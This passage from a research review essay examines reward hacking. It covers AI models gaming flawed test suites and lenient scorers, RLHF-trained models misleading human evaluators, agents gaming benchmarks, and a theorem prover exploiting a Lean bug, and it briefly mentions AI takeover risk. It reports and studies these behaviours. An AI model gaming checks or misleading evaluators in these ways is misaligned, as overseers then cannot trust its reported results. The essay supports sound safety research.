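In CoastRunners, the exploit depended on one lagoon with three targets. A reward model's loopholes can't be reduced to a short list, because its errors come from the same network weights as its correct judgements. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other gamed the scoring in a known way. Each model preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but was weak in some categories of gaming. When the bad answer left out expressions of uncertainty, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand more optimization, but they compared models with the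 same design and data.

The starting policy also differs. An Atari agent begins with random play and has to find an exploit by chance, while a language model has already been trained on text about test suites, flattery and cheating. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in the safety gridworlds, small games that researchers had built years earlier to test for unsafe behaviour. Without training on the tasks, the models earned high visible reward but did poorly on a hidden safety measure, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models hacked heavily during reinforcement learning after an earlier round of fine-tuning in which only 1% of the examples showed cheating.

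Developers usually anchor a language model to its starting policy with a KL penalty, which few game agents have. The penalty works best against exploits that the starting model almost never uses. A policy that always uses an exploit has moved 13.8 nats from the starting policy if the exploit's starting probability was one in a million, but only 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the more general point that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already near the starting policy.

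Finally, Atari researchers could hide the game score during training and check it afterwards. Open-ended answers have no such score, so researchers have to rely on judgments from people or a stronger model, which can be wrong. Programs and mathematics problems are easier to evaluate because hidden tests and known answers come close to a true score.

### Proxies that work early fail under more pressure

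For learned rewards, the best evidence is that quality rose and then fell in many experiments with reward models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds a direct comparison with a rule-based reward. It trained models on mathematics problems using different verifiers, which decide whether an answer is correct, and had GPT-4o check a sample of 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. One verifier was a small language model fine-tuned for the job. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged widely from GPT-4o's verdicts, while the rule-based verifier's rewards stayed close to them.

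Hand-written test suites can fail the same way. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on contest problems using an incomplete test suite with three known flaws. A model could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with. A 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

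Optimizing some proxies doesn't improve the intended behaviour even at first. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward checked only the form of the output and favoured refusing. As a 2-billion-parameter model trained on it, the reward rose while the quality of its answers got steadily worse. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that research agents gamed lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of proposals. Those programs withstood about as little optimization as the fitness function for braking aircraft.

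An inaccurate proxy can also be harmless. Wahi gives the example of a score that exceeds the true reward by the same constant for every answer. It still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting harder on it does no damage. A proxy that works early on therefore won't necessarily fail later, though its early success is only weak evidence that it will keep working.

### Failure comes suddenly

The merging car's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, whereas the gold reward in reward-model experiments changes smoothly enough to fit a formula with two constants. The structure of the errors may explain much of this difference.

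In the formula behind DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty gives answers exponentially more weight as their reward rises. Suppose one exploit earns more than every other answer, and the others all earn the same. The table shows how often the best policy uses the exploit as the exploit's reward advantage grows relative to the weight of the penalty.

| Advantage ÷ penalty weight | Exploit starts at 1 in a million | Exploit starts at 1 in 100 |
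| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.005% | 36% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 12 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 90% | Almost 100% |

Weakening the penalty in even steps still produces an abrupt change, because a rare exploit hardly ever appears until it dominates. When a reward model has small errors spread over thousands of answers, each increase in optimization pressure selects slightly more error, and average quality changes smoothly. A reward model with one very large error could still fail suddenly.

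Beigi and colleagues' test suite had a few strong exploits, and hacking appeared late, reaching a sustained rate of 25% around step 164 before rising to about 65%. They also report a threshold in model size. Under the same training, the final hacking rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion.

A steady rise with the logarithm of model size fits those three figures about as well as a jump at some threshold does. The rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling in size between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and by 17 between 7 and 14 billion. Testing models of 3 or 4 billion parameters would help show whether the rise is steady or sudden.

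Even a sudden failure may give some warning. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. The share of solutions on which the model gave clear answers to all three questions passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those that did well on the questions had an average hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those that did badly. These results are more encouraging than those from the weak detectors in the traffic and epidemic experiments, though the researchers knew all three holes in advance and tested only coding tasks.

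### More capable agents exploit more

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict this lesson. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and rerun tests of individual features, but hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. Almost all agents passed nearly every visible test. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest models still had one.

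In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the crudest reward produced hacking in 42.6% of outputs from the 2-billion-parameter model, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. That reward was still unsafe for the largest model, whose answers were worse in 54.9% of comparisons than those it gave before reinforcement learning, when it had only been fine-tuned on examples. A better reward, which also checked for keywords from a reference answer, cut the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9%.

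The designs differ in several ways that affect the result:

| Study | What became stronger | Reward | Trained on that reward? | Stand-in for the truth | Effect of strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Networks trained from scratch | Hand-written proxies | Yes | Known true reward | True reward fell for 5 of 9 proxies |
| Beigi and colleagues | Pretrained coding models | Tests with three known holes | Yes | Complete tests | More hacking |
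| Yao and colleagues | Pretrained image-and-text models | Hand-written scoring rules | Yes | A larger AI model's verdict | Less hacking |
| Zhao and colleagues | Finished coding agents | Visible tests | No | Hidden tests | Smaller gaps |

Some of SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't come from gaming the tests. A programmer who gets each feature right but cannot make them work together will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones for this reason. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits, so stronger models have smaller gaps mostly because they program better.

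The results on search fit the game record better. In these experiments, the model stayed the same and only the optimization pressure on the tests increased. Each agent worked inside a loop that produced successive versions of a program, and some loops kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. In one run, the agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop then selected a 2,900-line table of stored outputs instead, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the most severe cases often got worse.

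Beigi and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both trained their models but found opposite effects of size, perhaps because the exploits require different amounts of skill. A very small model may not program well enough to fool a test suite. Any model can refuse to answer a question, so a larger model's extra skill gives it no advantage in exploiting Yao and colleagues' reward.

A task's difficulty also depends on the model's capability. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five recent models text games that contained opportunities to cheat, and for most models and games the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it finds them easier. If developers give it harder tasks, it could start cheating more again.

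None of the four studies in the table used a learned reward model. There is little evidence that larger policies exploit learned reward models more. Gao and colleagues found almost the same peak for two policy sizes, and larger models were more robust in the DPO experiments.

Researchers disagree about how serious reward hacking will become as models improve. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect it to get worse because any score compresses complicated human aims and leaves blind spots that stronger optimization finds. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 Atari work on human comparisons, is more alarmed. He told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that models are rewarded for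 high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Yao and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that larger models and better rewards both reduce hacking but that neither is enough.

The coding experiments support Christiano's premise. Early in training, the reasoning of Beigi and colleagues' model usually described cheating solutions as correct. It identified the output as wrong in 11% of cases at step 40 and in 74% by step 200. But these experiments don't measure the chance of a takeover, and the falling rates of gaming in Yao and colleagues' results count against the idea that scale always makes gaming worse.

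### Failures are easy to see and patch

A wrong answer with a persuasive argument is easier to overlook than a burning boat going the wrong way around a course, and training on human approval could make such answers more common.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models of about 7 billion parameters. The models either answered a question about a long story and argued for their answer, or wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten for a program. They approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, although those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

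| Task | Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model for general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result comes from a hand-written reward that imitated how evaluators check code. Training on it made incorrect programs harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

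The story results now look less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training set-up hid most of the story. Their longer paper, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, reports that stories averaging about 5,000 tokens were cut to 482. The reward models did not see the story at all when scoring answers. A policy trained this way usually cannot find the right answer, and it earns reward by sounding convincing.

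Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer policy model and the full stories. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again and withheld the text from the reward model, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Shortening the stories therefore can't alone explain the first result, which may also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming models.

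Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. This is true of some training, but the original paper did not mention these limits. The human results show that models trained this way can mislead people, but the size of the effect in better-designed training remains uncertain. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

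*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training with human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) on a set of marketplace questions.

Hand-written scoring is easier to inspect than a learned reward model, but people still miss its flaws. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agents attempting 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of reward hacking in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks in another. In one task, an agent that was supposed to discover an efficient sorting procedure copied the best published one and got full marks. In one of Ganesan's autonomous runs, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction, and the score passed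 every automatic check.

Patches may not last either. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already hacking 40% of the time and closed two of the three holes in its tests. Whichever hole they left open, the model was exploiting it in 49% to 61% of its solutions within 60 steps. Training on the complete tests worked much better, cutting hacking to 6% in 20 steps and later to 3%. But the model could still find the exploits. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

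### Exact rewards hold

A proof checker is the closest thing to a win condition for a language model. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. If a model is rewarded only for proofs the kernel accepts, its reward is almost as exact as winning at Go, as long as the kernel works and the formal statement is the intended one.

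At least one model has exploited a bug in a reward based on formal proof checking. Lean has a command called "apply?" that searches for a known fact to finish a proof. Before version 4.20.0, the command could report success even though the kernel, which verifies proofs, had not checked the theorem. The bug bypassed the kernel and was not an error in it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the model's developers reported the exploit themselves.

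Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that would each have let someone prove a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). It did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The other bug did affect comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A separate checker, nanoda, did not have that bug, but Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda.

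Kumar had already published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was produced with AI assistance and relied on the second kernel bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after the report. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, that used an error outside the kernel. Two ways of running the same code gave different results when checking whether a piece of text was empty, and such a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The developers fixed part of the problem in about three hours and the rest within five days.

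These accounts do not describe a model learning the later bugs in training, but a model that searched widely enough could probably find similar ones. As with the bugs in Q\*bert and Asterix, a programmer can fix such errors in the code once someone identifies them, and can then recheck old proofs. A reward model's errors can't be fixed this way, because correcting one judgement means retraining the network, which may change other judgements.

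Errors in the formal statement are harder to deal with. *ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean results, checks separately whether a proof is genuine and whether its statement matches the original problem. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), one user described a test problem that was incorrectly translated into Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to have proved it by exploiting the mistake. Even a perfect kernel would have accepted that proof, because it was a valid proof of the wrong statement.
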